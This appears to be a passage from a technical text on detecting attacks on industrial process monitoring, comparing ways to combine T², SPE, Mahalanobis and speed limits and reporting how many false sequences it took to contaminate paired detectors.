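Raising an alarm only when both scores exceed their limits reduces false alarms, but an attacker then has to evade only one of them. With T² and SPE, for example, an attacker with full access could keep SPE at zero and shift the estimate by any amount without raising an alarm.

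A pair of detectors can be harder to contaminate if the two work on different timescales. Kravchik and colleagues combined a detector that examined two readings at a time with one that examined 22, and let either raise an alarm. For the larger of two attacks, contaminating the detectors separately took 8 and 5 false sequences, while contaminating both together took 62. The attack still succeeded, and they tested this pair only on artificial signals.

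A physical speed limit also works well with a domain limit. In the vessel example, the speed limit holds the shift to 0.19 points in the first hour, while a Mahalanobis limit caps the eventual shift. If the engineer allows enough tolerance for noise, the speed limit should seldom raise a false alarm, so the Mahalanobis limit can stay almost unchanged.
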